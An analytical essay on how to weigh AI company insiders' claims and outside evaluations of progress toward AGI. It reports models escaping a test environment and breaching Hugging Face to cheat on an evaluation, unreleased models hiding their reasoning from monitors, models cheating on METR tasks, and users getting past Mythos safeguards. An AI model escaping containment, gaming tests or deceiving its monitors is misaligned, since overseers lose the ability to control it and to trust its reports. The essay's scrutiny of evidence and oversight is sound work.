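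They also counted new apps in four large marketplaces. The number had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. The data can't separate these explanations, and they leave out software that companies write for their own use.

Increases in code output overstate gains in research productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, personally estimates that an eightfold increase in code at Anthropic makes its researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though some of his colleagues dispute this estimate.

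### Two attempts at open-ended research

Programming speed matters to claims about AGI mainly because many forecasters expect AI to take over AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether AI can do such research. They took the research questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an AI agent. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was built for. The papers weren't public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 for six days, with $3,000 for use of the model and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would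 a conference submission.

These are two case studies rather than a trial. The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing environments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

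They objected mostly to the agents' judgment. Both agents started with sensible ideas, close to those of the human authors, but dropped them after weak tests on small datasets. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals from inside a model and, when those failed, concluded that no such signal would work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same problems during the work, but the agents usually added caveats instead of changing their approach. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

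The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions themselves, so they may have been harsh. That probably didn't change the outcome, because both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit and would have failed for that alone. The small number of cases is a bigger limitation. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same ways, but both models are older than Astra, so these results don't show what Astra would do.

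Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators to predict what would happen. The median collaborator gave a 30% chance that a paper would be good enough for at least a weak acceptance. Ten of the twelve correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts, but nine of the eleven who answered a question about errors wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. People who work with AI can underestimate it too, so we can't correct their testimony just by assuming they exaggerate.

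### Which impressions to trust

People are more reliable when they report a particular thing they watched a model do than when they estimate its overall effect. The developers in METR's study could tell long jobs from short ones and, to some extent, which jobs suited AI. They went wrong when they had to compare months of work with how those months would have gone without AI. An engineer's report that an unreleased model fixed a certain bug overnight is riskier to fake and less prone to honest error than a report that the model has doubled the pace of research. A belief that AGI is two years away is even further from anything the engineer has seen.

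The insiders may still be right about AGI, because a very capable model could save little time for an expert who has to check everything it does. The size of the error in their impressions is unknown for the models of late 2026, because these experiments used earlier ones. METR has suggested running shorter trials with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. But it expects randomised trials to become more expensive as AI improves, because developers give up more when they are randomly assigned to work without it.

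## What companies report about models that outsiders cannot use

The best argument for trusting the staff of AI companies is that they know more about the models than anyone else. They use new models months before the public does, watch the training runs, and hear about the ones that failed. Outsiders see only the models a company thinks are worth selling, so they can't tell whether a good new model came from a reliable method or was the one success in twenty attempts. If a researcher has repeatedly seen larger models improve about as much as her colleagues predicted, she has better reason to expect the next improvement than someone who follows product launches.

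Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in his OpenAI essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026) that he and his colleagues had been testing their models on open problems in mathematics for more than a year. When they upgraded to a new model, answers to questions that some of them had thought about for years began to appear one after another in a Slack thread, which he says felt "deeply surreal". Anyone who read that thread at the time had evidence about AI that outsiders lacked.

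A little evidence also suggests that experiences like this change minds. The commentator Andrew Curran wrote that attitudes among people he knew at AI companies began to shift in June because of what they saw in internal tests. Selection can't easily explain a change of mind among people who already worked there. But the evidence is one man's impression of his acquaintances, as IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* more or less points out.

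Companies now openly hold models back. In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2" that appears to be more powerful than Mythos, its strongest known model, and said it had no plans to release it (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). This weakens an argument that was reasonable a couple of years ago, that companies probably had little to hide because fierce competition for customers would normally lead them to sell a far better model.

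Insiders may know what a model can do without knowing how far it is from AGI, and good access doesn't make them good forecasters. OpenAI's managers know more about its business than outsiders do, yet the company reportedly missed its internal targets for revenue and users (Axios, *AI's endless game of thrones*, 2026). This is only a loose comparison, because revenue depends on customers and rivals as well as technology. Outsiders also can't check what insiders have seen.

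### Reasons for secrecy

Companies have an ordinary commercial reason to keep results private. Pachocki's essay included figures on how well OpenAI's models learn during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. AI companies usually treat such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, and Pachocki admits that publishing them shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands.

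Companies also restrict access for safety reasons. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help both criminals and the people who repair those flaws. When OpenAI released Astra, it initially limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)).

Anthropic also has a legal reason not to publish pretraining figures like OpenAI's, because it sold shares to the public in the autumn of 2026. The blogger thezvi explains in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the company is in a quiet period until 14 December and has to be careful about what it publishes until then. Section 11 of the US Securities Act lets investors sue over false statements or important omissions in the document a company files before listing its shares. If Anthropic published such figures now, investors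 could ask why they weren't in that document.

These are all good reasons, but a company with a disappointing model could give them too, so outsiders can learn very little from secrecy alone about what a company has.

### Anthropic's figures about its own work

The most detailed self-report is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 article by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They argue that AI is already speeding up AI development, and that this could eventually lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. They say this hasn't happened yet and isn't inevitable. The table shows their main figures.

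| Anthropic's figure | Who or what judged it | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged in May 2026 | Software that attributes lines of code | The code's history and the attribution rules |
| Engineers merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024 | A count of lines | The code's history |
| Researchers produced 4 times as much with AI | 130 staff, estimating their own output | A trial with and without AI |
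| Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks | A Claude model | Records of the sessions and human graders |
| Claude made a small training program run 52 times as fast | A timer and fixed correctness checks | The program and the model |
| Claude chose a better next step than a researcher 64% of the time | A Claude model that knew how the session ended | Records of the sessions and human graders |

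The 80% figure is probably the most solid, and if anything it's too low, because Anthropic's software misses some of what Claude writes. But it measures who typed the code, which doesn't show who decided what the code should do. Claude clearly does more than type what engineers dictate. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the machines. Claude found the one obscure setting responsible in about two hours, work that Favaro and Clark say would normally take two to three days. They chose this example themselves, so it may not be typical.

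Favaro and Clark call the eightfold increase in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Their article first compares today's output with 2021–2025, then later with 2024 alone. Output was already climbing in 2025, so the increase can't be exactly eightfold in both comparisons. Kwa's estimate of a 2.5-fold gain is lower than the fourfold gain in the staff poll. Favaro and Clark also think the poll's figure is somewhat too high, citing METR's research on how developers overestimate such gains.

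METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey. In a review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. It thought the survey was little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before automating it completely. METR kept these criticisms in an updated review that allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make. So the outside reviewer was worried that the company might be underestimating the effect of its models, while people usually accuse AI companies of overestimating it.

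The timed test is the hardest to distort, because Anthropic fixes the goal and the measure of success in advance and gives every new model the same program to speed up. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. These figures depend on how inefficient the original program was, so they don't mean that Anthropic trains its models 52 times faster. Anthropic could fairly easily make the result checkable by publishing the program, so that outsiders could repeat the test on every Claude model they can buy access to and compare their results with Anthropic's.

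Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents the open research problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. If the researchers worked forty hours each, the agents had about ten times as many hours. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Kirgis and colleagues had human reviewers judge agents' papers as research, and those agents did much worse. Claude may be far better at raising a score than at deciding which questions are worth researching.

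Favaro and Clark offer their last figure as an early sign that this judgment is improving. Anthropic looked through real research sessions for moments when a researcher was about to waste time on a detour, and found 129. It showed Claude only what had happened up to each moment and asked what to do next. Another Claude, given the outcome of the session, decided whether Claude or the researcher had the better idea. Opus 4.5's idea was judged better 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64%. With 129 moments, each percentage could easily be off by eight points.

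The researcher had chosen badly at all of these moments, so a model could do well on this test and still have worse judgment overall. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If one decision in ten were bad and the rest were good, Mythos Preview would beat the researcher about 24% of the time. Quoting the 64% alone makes the model sound better than the researchers. Favaro and Clark say that the test isn't a like-for-like comparison, and they report the 20% in a footnote.

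They are less careful about the quality of Claude's code. In the main text they write that Anthropic's staff don't fully agree, though many think it is now about as good as human-written code. But they also highlight a sentence that presents that opinion as fact.

### An index that Claude rated

In September, Anthropic published a more systematic measure, the R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale developed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, the AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above,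 and none was at AL5.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its AI R&D work. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people did the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels of AI contribution. Anthropic concedes that AI companies have no standard method for this, and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky (Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*).

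Rating errors could change the index a lot. If Claude really led 18% of the work and the rater wrongly promoted a tenth of the rest to AL4, the index would be 26%. If Anthropic rated February's work in the same way, the low figure for that month suggests that the rater doesn't assign AL4 too readily. It could still make more mistakes now, because more tasks are close to the AL4 threshold. To check the ratings, an outsider would need to see how Anthropic arrived at the February figure, since the tasks come from July's records. People would then need to grade a random sample of those tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

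Even an accurate index could exaggerate how sudden a change was. A task that used to need a person's help five times and now needs it once might move from AL3 to AL4. If many tasks were just below the AL4 threshold in February, a modest improvement in Claude could move them all at once.

The index also doesn't measure speed. Suppose the 26% were a share of working time, and that work now took people no time. The other 74% would take as long as before, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because supervision takes time.

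### OpenAI's perplexity figures

OpenAI's main disclosure concerns what its models learn in pretraining. A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, usually words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. To measure log-perplexity, a tester takes the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, calculates its negative logarithm, and averages the results over the text. A lower score means better predictions. If a model gave the correct token a 50% chance every time, its log-perplexity would be 0.69 using natural logarithms, the usual choice.

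Pachocki reports figures for a set of OpenAI code that the company keeps out of training. The middle column shows each figure converted into the probability the model typically gave the correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki says appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
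| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

He argues that this one number largely describes the models' range of abilities, and that it will stay informative as ordinary benchmarks become too easy. But thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Users saw great progress in those years, mainly because OpenAI taught its models to reason at length before answering. Pachocki admits that such reasoning doesn't improve perplexity, though it makes models much more capable. So the measure didn't reflect most of the progress between 2023 and late 2025, and it would be odd to treat it as an IQ score.

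The scores then improved steeply in 2026. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI trends, worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but says it's possible, because OpenAI admits that it had little code that its models hadn't trained on. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, and may not have corrected the scores for this. If the new method produces fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to guess. A model that scored 0.91 on a text of 100 tokens would score 0.96 if the same text had only 95. This error would make the newer models look worse than they are, so it can't explain the improvement.

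Lower perplexity doesn't always mean more correct answers either. Suppose two models each make two predictions, with only two possible tokens each time. The first model gives the correct token a probability of 55% both times, and the second gives it 99% and then 45%. The first model's best guess is right both times and the second's only once, but the second has the lower log-perplexity, 0.40 against 0.60.

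In a footnote, Pachocki attributes the acceleration of 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only in smaller part to automation, though he adds that AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the latest models. He worries that AI will soon transform pretraining research as suddenly as it transformed mathematics, which he thinks is conceivable as early as 2027. His case would be much stronger if automation had already caused most of the acceleration, so the footnote is better evidence than most statements in a self-report.

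His forecast for the next models is hard to test because almost any impressive new ability would fit it. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at scores of 0.68 to 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, pointed out that no one predicted which abilities would appear at the earlier scores either. OpenAI could make the forecast testable by writing down now what a model at 0.69 should be able to do that a model at 0.76 can't.

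With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested one of its own models on the same code and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, roughly the level of the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The results are directly comparable because the two companies also divide text into tokens in the same way. This shows that somebody else can use the test, but Microsoft hasn't checked OpenAI's scores for OpenAI's models. An outsider would need both the models and the code to do that. OpenAI can't publish the code without risking that future models train on it, which would make the test worthless, but it could give the code to an outside body.

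### More than two dozen unnamed sources

On 24 November, two days after Pachocki's essay, the news site Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates said that both have unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones, and that many employees no longer believe anyone can release them safely. They said the models are difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or give misleading explanations that satisfy the people monitoring them. Some sources think the companies can fix this, and others want them to stop training new models.

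The article's two dozen sources all talk about the same two companies and probably the same few models, so they are far from two dozen independent pieces of evidence. They are also unlikely to be typical, so the article shows that the fear exists but not how common it is. If the companies had 5,000 technical staff between them and only 1% were alarmed, a good reporter could still find 50 alarmed people.

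Retellings have made the evidence sound stronger. Mills attributes her main claims to "sources", some of whom work outside the companies. Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to 'Trick Us'* (2026) describes these sources as more than two dozen employees. Mills also attributes the complaint that the companies' bosses are out of touch with safety risks only to "multiple" employees, but a line under Novara's headline attributes it to 24 sources.

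Anonymity makes it easier to exaggerate, since nobody can hold a source to what she said. But unnamed sources gain no fame from an interview, and those who own shares in their company could lose money if the public comes to believe that the company will never release its best models. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price for the first time on the day the article appeared, but doesn't claim that the article caused the fall. In February, some other insiders at AI companies resigned in protest or went public with their concerns (Axios' *AI+* (2026)), which takes more commitment than a confidential conversation.

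The replies from OpenAI and Anthropic make it more believable that they have much stronger models than the ones they sell. Neither company disputed this in the statements Mills quotes. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow down releases. Anthropic's said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

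But most of this testimony is about control, and a model could deceive its testers without being able to do most people's jobs. Mills writes that internal models have yet to far surpass human intellect in virtually every field. If Mills is right, Musk was wrong when he announced two days earlier that superintelligence had arrived. The unreleased models could still meet OpenAI's much lower standard for AGI.

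### What the companies gain and lose

Critics often attribute bold claims to financial motives. Anthropic published its June article as it prepared to go public, when it was valued at almost $1 trillion, as Fortune (2026) noted. Investors will pay more for a company's shares if they think it is about to automate research. But claiming that AGI is imminent also makes government intervention more likely. Before their planned share sales, both OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models didn't pose unacceptable risks.

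Selling shares also increases a company's legal risk from making false statements. If Anthropic invented its 26% figure, investors who lost money could sue. Vague optimism carries less legal risk because courts often treat it as ordinary sales talk. The threat of lawsuits should therefore increase an outsider's trust in specific figures much more than in a general statement that AGI is near.

A company can also tell its investors something different from what it tells everyone else. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in an essay for AI companies to slow down together. According to thezvi, Anthropic's filing before the share sale says that this call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". An investor who had taken the essay as a description of Anthropic's plans would therefore have been wrong. The difference isn't necessarily hypocritical,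 since a company can sincerely want a coordinated slowdown while planning to carry on until its competitors agree.

Pauses are harder to dismiss as advertising because they cost money. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out critical cybersecurity risks. Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if its models' abilities got ahead of its safety work (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). In September, OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months after its agents escaped from another test environment. Anthropic is giving up whatever it could earn by selling Model 2. A company with harmless, unremarkable models would have little reason to do any of this.

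But the pauses were responses to hacking and loss of control, so they are much stronger evidence about those problems than about AGI. The August delay was also short, since OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. A company can also keep using an unreleased model for its own research. Anthropic, which presumably had models of similar strength, said in August that it wouldn't need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its report.

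In the spring, Anthropic said its Mythos model was too dangerous to release because of its hacking abilities, and the US treasury secretary called in the heads of major banks to discuss it. Sceptics called the warning hype to attract investment, according to a summary in AInauten's *'Too powerful for the public'*. The warning was good publicity, but Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* accepts that the model was better at finding and exploiting security flaws and that the cautious approach was justified.

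Anthropic later released Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, and users apparently soon found a way around the safeguards. The US government then ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic said that in practice it had to disable both models for every customer. This weakens the advertising theory, because few companies would want publicity that leads a government to shut down their product. But Anthropic may not have foreseen the shutdown in the spring, so the shutdown doesn't settle the company's motives at the time.

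### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a site for sharing AI models. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the models did it to cheat on an internal evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack and had its own evidence of what happened, so the news didn't depend on OpenAI choosing to share it. The disclosure was also against OpenAI's interests. The breach is therefore better evidence of what unreleased models can do than anything in the companies' own reports.

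OpenAI had switched off its safeguards for the test, so the public versions of its models might have refused to do the same thing. Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank that studies AI policy, told reporters that the evaluations companies publish before a release may not represent the conditions in which those companies have used the models. He also called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable". Those tools were not rating Anthropic's research tasks, but his criticism is another reason to want people to check Claude's ratings.

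Accidents also give a lopsided view of the models companies have. A model that is good at hacking may break into a computer system and make the news. An unreleased model that could do an accountant's whole job would cause no such incident, so outsiders might not hear about it until the company disclosed it.

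## Tests by outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can test for an ability instead of waiting for an accident to reveal it. When someone other than the developer chooses the questions, runs the model and counts the correct answers, readers no longer have to trust the company that sells it. Outsiders also think of tests that the company's own staff didn't, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) points out. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives similar reasons for using outside testers.

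An outside evaluator testing an unreleased model depends on the company for access to the model, enough time with it, consent to the testing, and permission to publish. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they instead made three visits totaling six days, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after noticing gaps. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before it was published.

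### o3 and FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of a few hundred very hard math problems that Epoch AI had collected from mathematicians. The problems are unpublished, so models shouldn't be able to learn the answers from the internet, and a program can check each answer.

OpenAI ran this test itself and had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only around the time of the o3 announcement, and later said its contract had prevented it from doing so earlier. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding. OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions, and only a verbal agreement kept it from training models on them. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said he personally believed the score but couldn't vouch for it until Epoch AI had done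 its own test.

Epoch AI tested o3 when OpenAI released it in April 2025, and measured a score of about 10%. The difference from OpenAI's December result may have ordinary explanations, though some people took it as proof that OpenAI had cheated. OpenAI had said in December that it gave the model an unusually large amount of computing power. The two organisations also used different versions of the problem set. OpenAI's had 180 problems and Epoch AI's had 290. ARC Prize, a non-profit that had tested the December version of o3 on its own puzzles, confirmed that OpenAI had changed the model before releasing it.

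Epoch AI's test showed that customers couldn't get the performance OpenAI had advertised. Epoch couldn't check whether the December model had solved a quarter of the problems, because OpenAI never released it.

Epoch AI also withheld from OpenAI the solutions to about fifty problems to check for memorisation. A model that had memorised the other answers should do worse on these fifty. But the check would detect only fairly extensive memorisation, because a model that can solve a quarter of such problems without memorised answers would get anywhere from about 7 to 18 of the fifty right, depending on luck.

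Ideally, the developer would never see the evaluator's questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), a position paper, argues that research on access has mostly tried to protect the developer's secrets and has often overlooked the evaluator's. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a later pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". With this protection, an evaluator could test an unreleased model without revealing the test to its developer.

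### Two scores for Astra on one day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games without instructions. Players must experiment to learn what the controls do and how to win, and people generally succeed. ARC Prize, which created the test, ran OpenAI's model Astra on it and published two scores on the day the model was released.

Astra scored 62.7% on one harness and 99.9% on the other. A harness is the software that shows the model the state of the game and passes its moves back. Long games produce a lot of text, so the harness also has to manage what the model can still see of its earlier thinking. ARC Prize's standard harness works the same way for every company's models. The other harness used features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's memory.

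The lower score is right for comparing Astra with its competitors, because they took the test under the same conditions. There is a good case for using the higher score to judge what Astra can do. Human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago, and a model that has to work out the rules again after every few moves has a harder task. But if a model does well only with software its developer built, some of the credit belongs to that software, which is close to Marcus's complaint. Customers who use Astra through OpenAI's products may get both the model and the software, so they may not care about the difference.

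Guidance from AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, allows for both kinds of test. AISI distinguishes a model's best-case performance from its performance in expected real-world use, and asks evaluators to choose their settings accordingly. By this standard neither of Astra's scores is wrong, but quoting one without naming the harness leaves out part of the result.

The percentages also take into account how many moves Astra made, so they aren't the share of games it won. When ARC Prize launched the test, it scored each level by dividing the number of moves a good human player needed by the number the model needed, then squaring the result. A model that took ten times as many moves as the human would get 1% for that level. A model could score about 63% by finishing every level with 26% more moves than the human, or by matching the human on 63% of the levels and failing the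 rest. The first model would be much closer to general competence than the second, but both would get the same overall percentage.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is probably the most quoted outside measurement in debates about when AGI will arrive. It is the length of task that a model completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

To calculate it, METR first needs to know how long each task takes a person. It pays skilled people to do many of the tasks and estimates the time for the rest. Most tasks involve software, and they range from a few seconds to many hours. The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. In its simplest form, the curve is

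success rate = 1 / (1 + t/h)

where t is the time a person needs and h is the model's horizon. A model with a horizon of 8 hours would succeed at 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. METR's actual curves include another number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon doesn't describe how long the model works. It might finish an eight-hour task in twenty minutes.

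In June 2026, METR published three horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The model had often cheated by exploiting the test to get a passing score instead of doing the task, and the horizon depends on how METR counts those attempts. Counting them as failures gives the lowest figure, and counting them as successes gives the highest. METR didn't consider any of the three robust.

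Suppose, for example, that a model makes 30 attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours. It succeeds honestly in 12, cheats in 9 and fails in 9. The table uses the simple curve above.

| How to count the nine cheating attempts | Success rate | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 12 of 30, or 40% | 11 hours |
| Leave them out | 12 of 21, or 57% | 21 hours |
| As successes | 21 of 30, or 70% | 37 hours |

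A flatter curve spreads these answers further apart. METR also has few very long tasks and considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set. A horizon of 270 hours, almost seven working weeks, therefore comes mostly from extending the curve far beyond the tasks METR can test well.

No way of counting attempts that involve cheating is obviously correct. An employer who asked for working software and got a forged test result would call that a failure. But the model might have been able to do the task honestly, and then counting the attempt as a failure underestimates its ability. Leaving out the cheating attempts is reasonable if they involved typical tasks, but models may well cheat more when they are stuck.

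Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis think it is misguided to use METR's graph of rising horizons to predict what future AI will be able to do. Nathan Witkin, a research writer at New York University's business school, goes further and says the graph contains so many compounding errors that it shouldn't change anyone's mind.

METR's own research supports several of the complaints. Its human testers were usually new to the code they worked on. When METR compared such people with the regular maintainers of some of its own projects, the newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long. If that ratio held for all tasks, an 11.3-hour horizon would correspond to between about 40 minutes and just over two hours of work for someone who knew the code. Automatic scoring is another problem. In 2025, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from open-source projects. The model's code passed the automatic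 tests 38% of the time, but none of the work METR reviewed was good enough to use without changes.

Human time is also an odd measure of difficulty for machines. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers by hand takes a person longer than noticing that a colleague is upset, but a pocket calculator can do only the first. If some tasks that people do quickly are very hard for machines, a model could have a horizon of a month on METR's tasks and still be unable to do most jobs. METR tests mainly software tasks, so we couldn't detect this gap from its horizon.

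The best defence of the graph is that many of these errors affect all models in the same way. If every human time is five times too long, every horizon is too, but horizons still take the same time to double. This defence works for slow human testers but not for cheating, because some models cheat much more than others.

Witkin's conclusion implies that the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, which seems too strong. If AGI were a few years away, we would expect models to be getting better at long programming tasks, and a graph that had been flat since 2023 would have been strong evidence against predictions of AGI soon. A rising graph must therefore be at least some evidence for those predictions. But it is also compatible with Erdil's view, so the ratio may not be far above 1 when comparing his view with the optimists'.

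### A hacking test on a withheld model

A more direct answer to the complaint about access came in April 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding from general release, and published the results.

The main test was a simulated attack on a company's computer network. It had 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete all of them, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos also solved 73% of a separate set of expert-level hacking problems.

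Mythos made only ten attempts on the network, so its true success rate there could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The institute also warned that its network was easier than many real ones, because nobody was defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. So the test doesn't show that Mythos could break into a well-defended company.

The institute's finding makes it hard to maintain that Anthropic's warning about Mythos was only publicity. The institute is a government body with no product to sell, and it found that Mythos was better in this area than any model it had tested before. The finding doesn't automatically justify Anthropic's decision to withhold the model, but it shows that the ability behind the decision was real.

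Outsiders still have to trust the institute about the result. The institute recommends in its published guidance that reports let other people replicate the results, but hardly anyone can replicate a test when both the model and the network are private. However, the institute is a government laboratory testing another organization's model, so trusting it is different from trusting Anthropic about its own. The result is also about hacking ability, which no common definition of AGI treats as sufficient.

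### The offer to let evaluators inside

In all of these tests, a company gives evaluators temporary access to its model. In September 2026 Amodei proposed going further by having staff from outside organisations work inside the company as embedded evaluators. He said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access".

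On 18 September a coalition of evaluation groups answered with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it at first, including Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The letter sets out five conditions:

- Evaluators must be meaningfully independent. AI companies can't own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on what they find.
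- Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms. The company may redact their reports only for a limited time and only to protect certain interests, such as trade secrets and public safety.
- Companies must not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, including through lawsuits, and evaluators' funding should survive such conclusions.
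- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

The forum isn't neutral. Transluce's *Governance* says that the non-profit, which tests AI models, founded and chairs the forum. Several signatories run organisations that could expect to be embedded, so they have an interest in generous terms. But most of the conditions would be familiar to a financial auditor, and signatories such as Hinton and Russell don't run evaluation firms.

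According to Reuters, two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI privately wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports at first. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information. Anthropic had by then picked its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, but hadn't settled what Faculty could see or how it would report.

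### What had happened by December

OpenAI announced its first four embedded evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms come from the evaluators' own announcements, such as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and from the long extracts in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

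| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves in advance which employees they can talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no published results about internal-only models |
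| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

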